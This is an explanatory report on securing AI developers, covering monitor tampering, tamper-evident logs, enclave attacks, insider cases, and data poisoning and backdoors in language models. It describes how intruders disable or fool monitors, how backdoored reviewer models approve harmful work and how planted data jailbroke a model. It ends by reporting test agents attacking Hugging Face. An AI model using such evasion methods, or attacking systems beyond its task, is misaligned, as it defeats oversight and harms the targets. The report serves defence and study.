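Many account thefts begin with phishing, in which a fake message or website tricks someone into revealing a password. Phishing-resistant login replaces the password with a cryptographic key on the user's device that works only with the genuine site, so a fake site gets nothing it can reuse. This protects people who log in, but not an API key that a programmer has left in a public file, because software uses an API key without anyone logging in.

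Short-lived credentials limit how long a thief can use a stolen key. If a key expires after an hour, someone who steals it at a random moment can use it for half an hour on average, whereas a permanent key works until somebody notices. The benefit disappears if the thief controls the machine that requests new keys, because they can keep getting new ones. The developer can make this harder by tying each key to particular equipment and networks, and by requiring a fresh login at intervals.

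Neither measure affects false accounts, because their owners log in with their own credentials. Identity checks do affect them, mainly by making each account more expensive. If a false account cost $5 to set up, a network of 20,000 would cost $100,000. A stricter check that raised the price to $200 would bring the total to $4 million. In RAND's grades, a crime syndicate (OC3) could afford the first network, but only a state operation (OC4) could afford the second. Anthropic has tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and startups, the routes that fraudsters exploited most. Stricter checks also burden honest customers, especially those without the right documents, and attackers can still pay real people to open accounts.

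The agencies also propose giving suspected distillers slightly worse answers, or a weaker model, without telling them. A banned operator will know to switch accounts, while a quiet reduction in quality may spoil the data the operator is collecting. But the agencies also report that distillers test answer quality to detect such countermeasures. SecureWorld notes that developers could make mistakes, since a large business or a team running benchmarks can resemble a distillation campaign. Honest customers who are given worse answers may never find out, whereas they could appeal a ban.

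The most useful control on suppliers is to give each contractor access only to the models their work requires. The server should check that permission on every request, so that nobody can use a model without permission just by knowing or guessing its location. If the press accounts of the Mythos case are accurate, either the vendor's environment lacked this check or the permissions were too broad. Access should also end automatically when a contractor finishes a task or changes jobs.

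The developer also needs the supplier's login records, because its own logs may show only that a request came from the supplier. The supplier's records show which employee was using which machine, but not what they asked the model to do. If the two share their logs promptly, they can match each request to a person and investigate any that didn't come from someone on the project. A contract signed before access begins can require this sharing and set how quickly the supplier must report a suspicious login. Otherwise, the developer may have to request the records after an incident, when the supplier may already have deleted them.

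## Tampering with the monitors and their records

An intruder inside a developer's systems can do damage without stealing or changing the model. If they can reach the computers that run the monitoring, they can change what staff see. This could hide a theft of the weights, let an accomplice's prohibited requests through, or remove the evidence afterwards. Staff who don't know about the tampering will keep relying on the monitor, and may take risks they would avoid if they knew it wasn't working.

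### What an intruder can change

A monitor receives data, applies rules to it and records or reports the result. An intruder can interfere at any of these stages, and a check that reveals one kind of interference may miss the others:

| Interference | Example | What staff see | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping the monitor | Switching off a classifier or blocking its alarms | No alarms | A test event that raises no alarm |
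| Feeding it false input | Making one user's requests look like another's | Normal verdicts on the wrong data | A second, independent record of the same activity |
| Changing its rules | Exempting one account from checks | Normal alarms about everyone else | Comparing the running rules with an approved copy |
| Altering its records | Deleting or rewriting log entries | A false history | A copy or fingerprint of the log kept elsewhere |

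Stopping the monitor is the crudest method. If the intruder instead exempts one account out of a million, the number of alarms hardly falls. Feeding the monitor false input is harder to detect by inspecting it, because its software, rules and logs are all in order. Altering the records doesn't prevent an alarm, so it hides an attack only if nobody has acted on the alarm yet. If the monitor is a language model, an intruder could also plant hidden behaviour in its weights.

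### Detecting a silent failure

If staff know a monitor has failed, they can stop the agents, hold back risky requests or keep the traffic for later review. If it fails silently, they keep the service running and may take the lack of alarms as a sign that nothing is wrong. They also don't know when the failure began, so they can't tell how much old traffic to review. The classifiers that should have checked Anthropic's contractors were off for about 11 months.

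A developer can make a silent classifier failure visible by having the service fail closed, meaning that the server withholds each answer until the classifier returns a verdict. If the classifier stops, customers then complain as they would about any other outage. But a classifier fault also takes down the whole service, so a company worried about lost revenue may prefer to let answers through unchecked.

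Another method is a heartbeat, a short signal that the monitor sends at fixed intervals to a separate computer, which raises an alarm if several signals in a row fail to arrive. An intruder could stop the monitor and imitate its signal, so the monitor should sign each signal with a secret key. Each signal can also include the number of requests the monitor has checked. If the servers have answered a million requests in an hour and the monitor has checked none, monitoring has failed. This comparison could have exposed the failure at Anthropic within hours, if the count of answered requests included the contractors' traffic.

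A heartbeat doesn't show whether the monitor's verdicts are right. To check them, the developer can mix test events into ordinary traffic without telling the operators. These events are harmless imitations of an attack that the monitor should flag. If an alarm appears on a reviewer's screen, the test has checked every step from the request's arrival to that screen. Anthropic's experiment with five harmful transcripts was a small test of this kind.

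A working monitor misses some attacks, so one missed test is weak evidence that it has failed. Suppose a monitor normally catches 90% of test events, and the developer plants one every hour. The chance that a working monitor misses three given tests in a row is 1 in 1,000. If staff investigate after three consecutive misses, they will discover within about three hours that a monitor has stopped working, and they will have a false alarm about once every 46 days. Testing every minute would shorten the delay to about three minutes but cause a false alarm about every 18 hours.

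Test events work less well against selective tampering. If the intruder has exempted only one account, tests sent from other accounts will all succeed. If every test comes from the same account, the intruder can leave the monitor working for that account and switch it off for the rest. Developers therefore need to vary the source and content of the tests, and keep the list of planned tests away from the systems they are testing. A better way to find a single exempted account is to compare the monitor's current rules with the approved version every few minutes, using a computer that the monitor's administrators don't control.

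### How a tamper-evident log works

When staff suspect an intrusion, they check the logs, so they need to know whether anyone has altered them. With a tamper-evident log, they can detect changes using a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short value called a hash. A common hash function, SHA-256, produces a 32-byte hash. The same data always gives the same hash, and changing even one letter gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different pieces of data with the same SHA-256 hash.

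In the simplest design, each entry's hash also covers the hash before it. If *eᵢ* is entry number *i* and *H* is the hash function, then

*h₁* = *H*(*e₁*), and *hᵢ* = *H*(*hᵢ₋₁* ‖ *eᵢ*) for every later entry,

where ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end. With five entries, the chain works like this:

1. The log server hashes entry 1 to get *h₁*.
2. It joins *h₁* to entry 2 and hashes the result to get *h₂*.
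3. It continues in the same way up to *h₅*, which therefore depends on all five entries.
4. An intruder changes entry 3. The stored *h₃* no longer matches the entry.
5. The intruder replaces *h₃* with the correct hash of the new entry. Now *h₄* is wrong, because it covered the old *h₃*.
6. Correcting *h₄* makes *h₅* wrong, so the intruder has to replace every hash from entry 3 to the end.

An intruder who controls the log server can recalculate the hashes to produce a false log with no internal contradictions. An ordinary computer can recalculate a billion hashes within an hour. The hash chain therefore protects the log only if someone else holds the latest hash. The developer could send that hash every minute to an auditor or another company, together with the number of entries so far. If the intruder then rewrites or removes an old entry, the log will no longer produce the hash the outsider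 holds. The outsider needs to store only a few bytes and learns nothing about customers' conversations.

The intruder can still falsify entries written since the last hash was sent off-site, so sending hashes more often leaves fewer entries exposed. They can also destroy the log. A hash chain makes tampering evident but doesn't prevent it, so it falls short of the "tamper-proof logging" that Banerjee and Aarne list among the protections AI infrastructure needs. Recovering lost entries requires a full copy of the log stored elsewhere.

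Verifying a single entry in a hash chain is slow because it requires recalculating every hash after it. A Merkle tree avoids this. The server hashes each entry, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats the pairing and hashing until one value remains. This value is called the root, and the outsider stores it.

With eight entries, the tree has three levels of pairing. To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the server supplies three hashes: one for entry 4, one that covers entries 1 and 2, and one that covers entries 5 to 8. A verifier then hashes entry 3 and combines the result with the three supplied hashes, one at a time in that order. If the final hash equals the root, entry 3 was in the log when the server calculated that root.

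Each doubling of the log adds only one hash to the proof. For a log with 2³⁰ entries, or about a billion, the proof consists of 30 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 960 bytes. A customer could use such a proof to check that a developer had logged a particular request, without seeing anyone else's. A similar short proof shows that today's log contains all of yesterday's entries in the same order. However, a dishonest server could keep two logs and give different roots to different people, so those who hold the roots need to compare them.

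These proofs show that nobody changed an entry after the server wrote it, but not that the entry was true or that the server recorded everything that happened. An intruder who controls the program that writes the entries can write false ones, and the log will preserve them like genuine ones. If an event never reaches the log, the hashes won't show that it's missing. Numbering events on the computer where they occur helps, since a jump from 41 to 43 shows that one is missing, but an intruder who controls that computer can number the remaining events without a gap.

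### The 2023 Microsoft intrusion

In a spying operation against Microsoft's email service in May and June 2023, intruders got into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary and the American ambassador to China. The log entries were misleading, and many victims had no logs at all. The fullest account is *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel that investigated major cyber incidents. It links the intruders, a group Microsoft calls Storm-0558, to China.

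The group had stolen a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016. Microsoft used such keys to sign the tokens that let users into their accounts, so the group could make valid tokens of its own. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's checks let it open business and government accounts too. The email servers accepted the intruders as genuine users. A hash chain would have kept the records of their visits intact, but it would not have shown that the users were impostors.

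The US State Department, a Microsoft customer, noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did. It had written its own alert rule to detect unusual programs reading its mailboxes. Its security team saw something odd on 15 June, and the rule raised several alerts the next day. The activity could have been normal, and the rule had produced false alarms before, but the team investigated and contacted Microsoft that same day, about a month after the first known access on 15 May. Microsoft took another ten days to discover that someone was forging tokens with its key. In total, the group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

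The rule worked only because the State Department had paid for a premium licence, which customers needed to see the log the rule depended on. The Commerce Department had no such licence, and Microsoft had never collected the past records that the department asked for. Microsoft first told the department that the group had taken its data on 21 June, but logs Microsoft provided later showed access from 6 June. British victims also lacked the fuller logs, so the NCSC could not verify what Microsoft told it about earlier activity.

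CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, tried to reproduce the attack and concluded that the intruders could not have avoided creating entries in the premium log. But the Cyber Safety Review Board heard that the log was so large that few organisations with access to it analysed it in detail. The State Department had a dedicated security team with three years' experience with suspicious mailbox access.

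Microsoft's own records had a more serious gap, with no logs showing how or when the group stole the key. Its staff examined 46 hypotheses, ranging from an insider to a quantum computer. In September 2023 Microsoft announced that the key had probably leaked through a crash dump, a snapshot of a failed program's memory. It soon realised that it had no evidence of a dump containing the key, but did not correct the statement until March 2024. Until the cause is known, neither Microsoft nor its customers can be sure that the same route is closed.

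The board recommended that cloud companies log all access to their signing keys and keep those logs for as long as a key is in use, plus at least two years. For a key created in 2016 and revoked in 2023, that means about nine years, far longer than many companies keep their logs. The board also wanted customers to get at least six months of records of all access to their data, at no extra charge.

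Longer retention helps an investigation, but another of the board's recommendations could have blocked the forged tokens immediately. A provider can keep a list of every token it issues and reject any token that isn't on it. Google already did this for much of its identity system. The method works because the intruder has to falsify both the token and the list, and the provider can keep the two on separate systems.

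After Microsoft revoked the key, its own systems no longer signed anything with it, so any further use had to come from the intruders. This gave Microsoft an unusually good detector, with so few false alarms that an alarm was reliable even though attacks are rare. AI developers can create similar detectors deliberately by leaving a fake credential where only an intruder would look for it and raising an alarm if anyone uses it.

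AI developers also have signing keys. If an intruder stole one used to issue customers' credentials, account-level monitoring would attribute the intruder's misuse to honest customers. Those customers might notice the strange activity first, if they had usable logs. This supports Anthropic's and OpenAI's plans to send alerts to customers, at least where the customer is the victim. But in Microsoft's case, only one of the 22 organisations raised the alarm, and it had unusual resources. Microsoft had to identify most of the other victims itself.

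### Attestation and confidential computing

Comparing records works better if the developer also knows which program wrote them. An intruder who controls a server can make its software report whatever they like, so attestation gets evidence about the software from the hardware instead.

It is usually part of confidential computing, in which a program runs inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), or secure enclave. The hardware encrypts the enclave's memory and isolates it from the rest of the machine. Schneier (2025) explains in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that an enclave can keep a cloud company from seeing what its customer is computing, and can produce signed evidence that it ran the customer's code. According to Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail*, modern enclaves can cover an entire virtual machine or AI chip and should stay secure even if an attacker fully controls the host.

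For a monitor, the process could work as follows:

1. When the monitor starts, the hardware calculates a hash of the code and settings in the enclave. This hash is the measurement.
2. A distant computer, the verifier, sends a random number, so that nobody can reuse an old reply.
3. The processor signs the measurement and the random number with an attestation key. The chip's maker certifies that this key belongs to a genuine processor.
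4. The verifier checks the signature and the certificate, and compares the measurement with that of the approved version of the monitor.
5. If everything matches, the verifier gives the monitor a secret key, which the monitor uses to sign its verdicts.

An intruder can still run an altered monitor, but it won't receive the key needed to sign verdicts. If the servers release answers only with a correctly signed verdict, the altered monitor can't approve anything. The developer has to protect the verifier and the list of approved measurements more strictly than the monitor, since an intruder who adds an altered monitor's measurement to the list will get that monitor accepted.

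Anyone relying on a successful attestation must still trust that the chip's design is sound, that its maker certifies only genuine keys, and that the approved code does what its authors intended. The measurement identifies the code but doesn't show whether it has flaws. It also describes the program as it started, so it may not change if an intruder exploits a flaw while the program is running. Attestation helps make a monitor tamper-proof, as Anderson required, but doesn't show that all the traffic reaches the enclave.

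#### Physical attacks on enclaves

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix showed that someone with physical access to a server could defeat these protections. Their attack, called TEE.fail, uses a small device attached to the server's memory. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the equipment costs less than $1,000. Earlier research had put the cost of similar equipment at around $170,000. The researchers extracted secret keys from enclaves on Intel and AMD processors, including, in some cases, the attestation keys of fully updated machines. Other researchers had published two other attacks weeks before.

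A stolen attestation key does more damage than a leak of one enclave's data, because whoever has the key can sign a false measurement and get a server running altered code past the verifier's check. SecurityWeek reports that stolen keys also undermine Nvidia's confidential computing, letting an attacker run AI software without the protections that the check should guarantee. The developer would then have a valid signature on a false report that its monitor was intact.

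Neither Intel nor AMD intends to release mitigations, according to SC Media, so a developer can't expect a software fix and has to keep attackers away from the machines. The attacker also needs control of the operating system's kernel, as Schneier notes, but the attack takes only about three minutes.

TEE.fail requires attaching a device to the server, so enclaves and attestation remain useful against attackers who break in over the internet. The attack matters more for servers in a rented data centre, where the cloud company's technicians can reach the hardware. Confidential computing was supposed to remove the need to trust them. The attack also matters for verifiers that accept any genuine processor, since an attacker might deceive them with a key taken from their own server. Developers can reduce this risk by accepting only processors on a list of machines whose location they know.

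Security specialists still expect a lot from the technology. For *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society ranked ways to improve AI security. They placed confidential computing fourth in importance and a tamper-resistant hardware module for weights eighth, but neither was among the six they considered most cost-effective. Some of the paper's authors disclose that they work for companies that sell security assessments or tools for monitoring agents, though this gives them no obvious reason to favour enclaves.

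### Insiders and the two-person rule

Data-centre technicians already have physical access to the hardware, and administrators can change a monitor's settings without exploiting any flaw. Attestation gives little protection against administrators who are allowed to approve new versions of the monitor. The developer can limit what any one technician or administrator can do.

Separation of duties divides a sensitive process among people who don't control each other's part of it. For example, engineers who run the models should not be able to change the classifiers, and those who maintain the classifiers should not be able to delete the logs. Someone outside both groups can hold the log's latest hash and plant the test events. With this separation, an administrator who switches off an alarm leaves a record they can't remove.

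Dual authorisation means that the system carries out a given action only after a second person approves it. Anthropic already requires this for certain actions. For monitoring, it makes most sense for rare changes with large effects, such as disabling a classifier, exempting an account, deleting logs or approving a new measurement. A second person might have questioned the setting that switched off the classifiers for Anthropic's contractors, but only if they had been shown the change in a form they could understand.

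Requiring two administrators to approve any change to a monitor makes it harder for a corrupt insider to tamper with it. As a rough calculation, suppose 20 administrators can change a monitor, and each has an independent 1% chance of becoming corrupt in a given year. The chance that at least one becomes corrupt is about 18%, but the chance that at least two do is only about 1.7%. The risk of collusion is lower still, because the two would have to find each other. The rule also protects honest staff, since an extortionist gains less by threatening someone who can't act alone.

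Careless approval removes much of this benefit. If approvers accept half of all requests without reading them, each attempt by a corrupt administrator succeeds about half the time, and the yearly risk in the example rises from 1.7% to about 10%. The two people may also share a manager who can pressure both, or an intruder may steal both logins. Whoever administers the approval software could approve a request without asking anyone, so that software is also part of the monitor's trusted computing base.

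Emergencies need a separate arrangement, because staff will probably look for ways around a rule that gives them no legitimate way to deal with an outage. If a faulty classifier blocks all customers at night, the engineer on duty may have no colleague available. A developer could let one person switch the classifier off, but make the permission expire after an hour and send an alert that this person can't suppress.

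### The case of Linwei Ding

Dual authorisation offers much less protection against an employee who copies documents they need for their work. Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 as a software engineer on the systems that run its AI supercomputers. According to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023. The files concerned Google's AI chips and the software that coordinates thousands of those chips, not model weights. During that time a Chinese start-up offered him the post of chief technology officer, and he later founded his own company in China.

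Google had the kinds of monitoring that security guides recommend. It logged file transfers, and automated tools and analysts checked badge scans and logins for signs of risk. The security team received an alert if someone's account was in use in one place while their badge opened a door in another. Ding nevertheless copied files for almost a year, using a method that prosecutors said helped him avoid immediate detection.

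Google noticed only a later upload, which he made from China on 2 December 2023. When an investigator questioned him on 8 December, he said he wanted the files as evidence of his work, and he signed a statement that he had deleted all copies. He resigned on 26 December. Three days later, Google learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a company. It then suspended his access, searched his past network activity and found the earlier uploads.

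The evidence had been in Google's logs since May 2022, about 19 months before anyone looked for it. The logs were genuine, and the failure was in detection rather than tampering. Searching his history on 8 December would have required no more data than searching it on 29 December. The delay may have mattered, because according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he downloaded the stolen files to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned, so he did it after signing the statement.

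The badge records were misleading in a different way. On 4, 6 and 8 December, a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google building in the United States while Ding was in China. The door system correctly recorded that someone had used the badge, but the entries made it look as if Ding was in the building. A tamper-evident log would not have exposed the deception, because nobody had altered the entries. Google discovered it by watching camera footage of the entrance, a separate record that showed who had held the badge.

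In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that the judge threw out the espionage counts in August because prosecutors had not produced enough evidence that Ding intended to benefit the Chinese government or knew he would. The trade-secret convictions stood, and Ding is appealing.

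On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. This was more than the standard range, which NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* gives as zero to six months. He must also pay over $189,000 in restitution and a $25,000 fine, according to Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology*. In October the US government sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). Penalties like these may deter some employees, but they can't make Google's designs secret again, and they are hard to enforce against someone who has already left the country. The FBI searched Ding's home on 6 January 2024, the day before he was booked on a one-way flight to Beijing.

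## Tampering with the model itself

An attacker can secretly change how the model behaves instead of tampering with the monitors or their records. One way is to break into the servers that store the weights and alter them, but this may not be necessary. A model learns from training data, much of it from the public web, so someone who gets text into that data can influence the model from outside the company. Researchers call this data poisoning.

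### Sabotage, backdoors and secret loyalties

Developers can usually notice sabotage, because they test a model's performance throughout training. A backdoor is harder to notice, because it stays hidden until a trigger activates it, such as a particular phrase or a sign that the model is working on a certain organisation's code. A model with a full secret loyalty would promote somebody's interests across many situations without needing a trigger, and would adapt its behaviour to avoid discovery.

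| Change to the model | When it shows | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage | All the time | Feasible, but routine tests would probably reveal it |
| Political bias | Whenever the topic comes up | Feasible, but repeated questions on the topic would reveal it |
| Backdoor | When the trigger appears | Shown in many experiments and reported at least once outside them |
| Narrow secret loyalty | In one kind of situation | Shown in test models |
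| Full secret loyalty | Whenever there is an opportunity | Projected |

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built the first test models with a narrow secret loyalty. They trained models of three sizes, up to 32 billion parameters, to encourage users towards extreme acts, such as political violence, that would benefit one politician. The models did so in about 70% of the conversations meant to trigger this behaviour, and in at most 1% of similar conversations about other politicians. The training took about 60,000 conversations, whereas a backdoor that gives a fixed reply to a fixed phrase worked every time after fewer than 900 examples.

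These models did not plan on the politician's behalf. Banerjee and Aarne think that current models lack the awareness of their situation, intelligence and independence needed for a full secret loyalty, but that they may acquire them soon.

### True records of a compromised model

A compromised model can do harm even when every log entry is accurate, unlike a stolen key, which causes the log to record the wrong user. Suppose an honest customer asks a coding agent for a login page, and a backdoor in the model makes the agent add a flaw that lets the attacker in. The account is genuine, the request is permitted, and the log contains exactly the code the agent wrote. Attestation confirms that the server ran the approved software. The attacker may never have used the service, so the developer may have no account to ban.

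Monitoring can still catch blatant behaviour, such as an agent sending files to an unknown server. A software flaw is harder to recognise as an attack because models that nobody has tampered with write flawed code too. In an invented example, reviewers find serious flaws in 2% of an ordinary agent's changes, and a backdoor raises this to 3% for one government's software. The developer would have to think of comparing that government's changes with other customers', and would then need to review about 3,800 from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

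### When the altered model is the reviewer

Some developers use models to check the work of other models, as Anthropic does with its internal agents. If the reviewing model has a backdoor, an attacker who knows the trigger can get harmful work approved. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) covers roughly 800 deliberately backdoored models, including simple cases of this. Some act as safety classifiers that label harmful requests "safe" when a trigger appears and "unsafe" otherwise. The backdoors hardly affected performance on ordinary tasks, although some models scored unusually on a test of truthfulness.

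Planted test events can reveal that someone has switched off a monitor, but they would not reveal the tampering with this reviewer, which flags every test correctly because none contains the trigger. Having people read a sample of the reviewer's approvals is more promising, since the trigger has no effect on a person, but it takes a lot of staff time. If one approval in 100,000 is corrupt, staff would have to read about 69,000 approvals for an even chance of finding a corrupt one.

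A second reviewing model helps only if it doesn't share the backdoor. Anthropic's monitors for Mythos Preview run on an earlier Claude model, and two models from one developer may have learned from the same poisoned data. Banerjee and Aarne suggest using models from different developers to check each other. This approach works well against an insider at one company, but less well against poisoned data on public websites, which several companies may have collected. A developer would also have to send its internal records to a competitor or run someone else's open model.

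A compromised model could also affect its successors, because developers train new models partly on text written by older ones. In experiments on "subliminal learning", a model trained on another model's text picked up one of that model's traits, even though the text seemed unrelated to the trait. This happened only when both models shared a base model, as models from one company often do.

### How much poison an attacker needs

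Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison because they train on more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this by training 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. One hundred documents were too few, but 250 gave models of every size a backdoor, although the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training text.

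The backdoor in these tests did little harm. It made the model produce gibberish when the trigger appeared, an effect the researchers could measure without further training. In separate experiments, they poisoned the data for fine-tuning, the later training on selected examples, so that a trigger made models comply with harmful requests. There too, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor from the first stage of training survives the later stages that turn a raw model into a product. Continued training on clean data weakened one of their backdoors.

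Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested this with models of up to 4 billion parameters. They poisoned 0.1% of the data for the first stage so that a trigger would make the model run a command chosen by the attacker, then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that operate a computer. With a trigger that occurs naturally in the target's own requests, the largest agent ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the test prompts, compared with 10.5% for a rare string that an attacker would have to plant. The success rate on a single attempt may be much lower in both cases. Without the trigger, the agents almost never ran the command, and they scored the same as clean models on ordinary tests.

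The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, while 0.1% of Hu and colleagues' data was 100 million tokens. With about 500,000 poisoned tokens, their largest agent still ran the command sometimes. Making an agent run a command reliably therefore probably takes more poisoned data than making a model produce gibberish. The success rate rose steeply with model size, from 13.1% for the smallest agent to 92.7% for the largest, but all the agents were tiny by commercial standards, and the trend may not continue in larger models.

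### Looking for hidden behaviour in a finished model

An auditor without access to the weights can only question a model and study its answers. Lamerton and Roger tried five such techniques, with 30 attempts each per model. None revealed the model's loyalty to a politician when the auditor didn't know who the politician was, even if the auditor knew what kind of conversation triggered it. Thirty attempts are too few to rule out a success rate of several per cent. When the auditor knew who the politician was, the highest success rate was 17%, but an auditor of a real model would have no reason to suspect one politician over thousands of other people.

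Auditors who have the weights can also scan a model for backdoors. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents a scanner that extracts text the model memorised from its training data and scores fragments by how closely their effects resemble a trigger's. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that gave a fixed reply, and raised no false alarm on 13 clean ones. With so few clean models, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as 20%. The models had at most 14 billion parameters. Microsoft says the method has more difficulty with backdoors whose output varies, such as insecure code, which would be more useful to a spy than a fixed reply.

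Hughes and colleagues tested larger models, up to 70 billion parameters. Their defender had the weights and knew which behaviour to look for, but had no training data and no clean model for comparison. Three methods that search automatically for an effective trigger never found the planted one. Trying about 24,000 candidates one at a time identified it wherever the backdoor worked well, but the researchers had put the real trigger on the list. A defender could test every individual word this way, but not every three-word phrase, because 24,000 words can form about 14 trillion of them. Poisoned models also tended to be easy to talk out of their refusals in general, which can alert an auditor who never finds the trigger.

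Some methods find the topic of a trigger without finding its exact form. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test of one such method on a model whose backdoor trigger was a marker containing the word "deployment". The method ranked phrases about deployment first. None of them activated the backdoor, but an auditor would know to search that topic next.

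Detecting a backdoor when it activates seems easier. A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers the model calculates while processing text. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which probes detected triggered inputs with an AUROC above 99%, meaning that a probe would score a random triggered input higher than a random ordinary one more than 99% of the time. The researchers had trained the probes without examples of the trigger or the harmful behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports nearly perfect separation of triggered and ordinary inputs in models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, using known, harmless triggers.

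A detector with a high AUROC can still raise too many false alarms if only a few requests in a billion contain a trigger. Researchers had also planted these backdoors themselves, and Lamerton and Roger consider it an open question whether probes would work on a model trained to evade them.

### Four defences and their gaps

Since no single method is reliable, Banerjee and Aarne recommend combining four:

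| Defence | What it does | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure security | Keeps intruders away from weights, training data and data filters | Poison in public data; insiders with authority to make changes |
| Data auditing | Filters training data and records where it came from | Disguised poison, or a few documents among billions |
| Model auditing | Tests the finished model and examines its weights | Triggers that nobody thinks of testing |
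| Monitoring in deployment | Checks and restricts what the model does in use | Harm that looks like an ordinary mistake; a compromised reviewer |

Data auditing did well in Lamerton and Roger's experiment, in which another model rated 100 random training conversations for signs of danger. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating were poisoned. At 3.125%, one of the three with the highest rating was. Sampling works only when poison is this common. If 0.00016% of documents were poisoned, a sample of 100 would include a poisoned one about once in 6,000 tries, so the developer would have to screen all of its data.

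A filter that catches 99.9% of poisoned documents would raise the number an attacker must plant from 250 to 250,000. Banerjee and Aarne calculate that this would still be only about 0.0003% of the data for a model trained on 100 trillion tokens. False alarms are less of a problem here than for a security team that has to investigate alerts, because software can simply discard suspicious documents, but discarding too much good text makes the model worse.

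A more basic difficulty is that poisoned training data can be disguised. Banerjee and Aarne cite one experiment in which a model failed to filter out the poisoned samples even after researchers had told it exactly how the attack worked. In another, neither the trigger nor the resulting behaviour appeared in the training data. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) requires developers to screen all outside data but calls reliable detection an open research problem.

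### What signed weights prove

An attacker who can reach the servers might replace the approved weights with a poisoned version instead of tampering with the training data. Signed weights protect against this. The developer calculates a hash of the approved file and signs it with a secret key. Each inference server recalculates the hash before loading the weights and at intervals afterwards, and refuses a file that doesn't match. Banerjee and Aarne also want several people to authorise each deployment, after an independent check that the file is the one that passed the tests.

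The signature proves that the file is the approved one. If the model was already poisoned when staff approved it, the signature is still valid, and the check ensures that every server runs the compromised version.

The weights change at every step of training, so the developer has no fixed file to sign. It can instead keep provenance records of the data, settings and intermediate versions that produced the model. Complete records are impractical, since storing every version from a hypothetical run of 100,000 steps with 2-terabyte weights would take 200,000 terabytes. Auditors could repeat parts of the training and compare the results, but training runs usually can't be reproduced exactly, so a small difference may not be a sign of tampering.

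Recording data provenance takes less work. The developer records each document's source and date and, if a model wrote the text, which model. These records don't show that a document is harmless, but if someone later discovers a poisoned website or a compromised older model, the developer can find out which of its models learned from it.

### How likely are such attacks?

A sceptic can point out that few attackers have a good reason to poison a model. Banerjee and Aarne agree that criminals earn more from ransomware or stolen data, and that states have usually reserved sabotage for weapons programmes and critical infrastructure. An outsider who plants text on the web can't tell whether it will pass the filters, enter the training data or have the intended effect. Tests would reveal sabotage and broad political bias. The experiments also used models far smaller than the leading commercial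 ones.

The argument about tests doesn't extend to backdoors, since Hu and colleagues' poisoned agents scored as well as clean ones. An attacker can also keep trying after many failures if planting text takes few resources. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, acting alone, placed text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, and the planted text let users get past the model's safeguards. Banerjee and Aarne cite this as a real attack, though their source is an article that Pliny co-wrote. An insider is more likely to succeed than an outsider, because they can see the filters and reach the private data used in the later stages of training.

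Banerjee and Aarne consider states the most likely attackers and expect their interest in tampering with models to grow as AI becomes part of weapons and government work. The lack of known cases involving a state is weak evidence against this, because the available methods are poor at finding hidden behaviour when the auditor doesn't know what to look for. A developer that waits for a confirmed case before keeping provenance records may be unable to establish where its older training data came from.

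## When the AI system is itself the attacker

In the attacks described so far, a person chose the target. Claude carried out much of the GTG-1002 campaign, but people picked the victims and opened the accounts, which Anthropic could ban. An AI agent can also break into computers that nobody told it to attack. An agent with that skill may be able to break into the infrastructure around it, including the machines that hold its monitor, the logs and the keys. It already has some access, as an insider would, and banning an account doesn't stop it.

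In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The incident is unusually well documented. OpenAI published a technical report with dates and times, and Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined about 1,300 of the agents' transcripts in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for the research organisation Redwood Research.

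### Determination without motives

Part of a human attacker's determination is how much they want a particular target. It is hard to say whether a model wants anything, but a developer can still measure its persistence by recording how long it keeps working after its first attempts fail, how many other approaches it tries, and whether it stops at the limits of its task.

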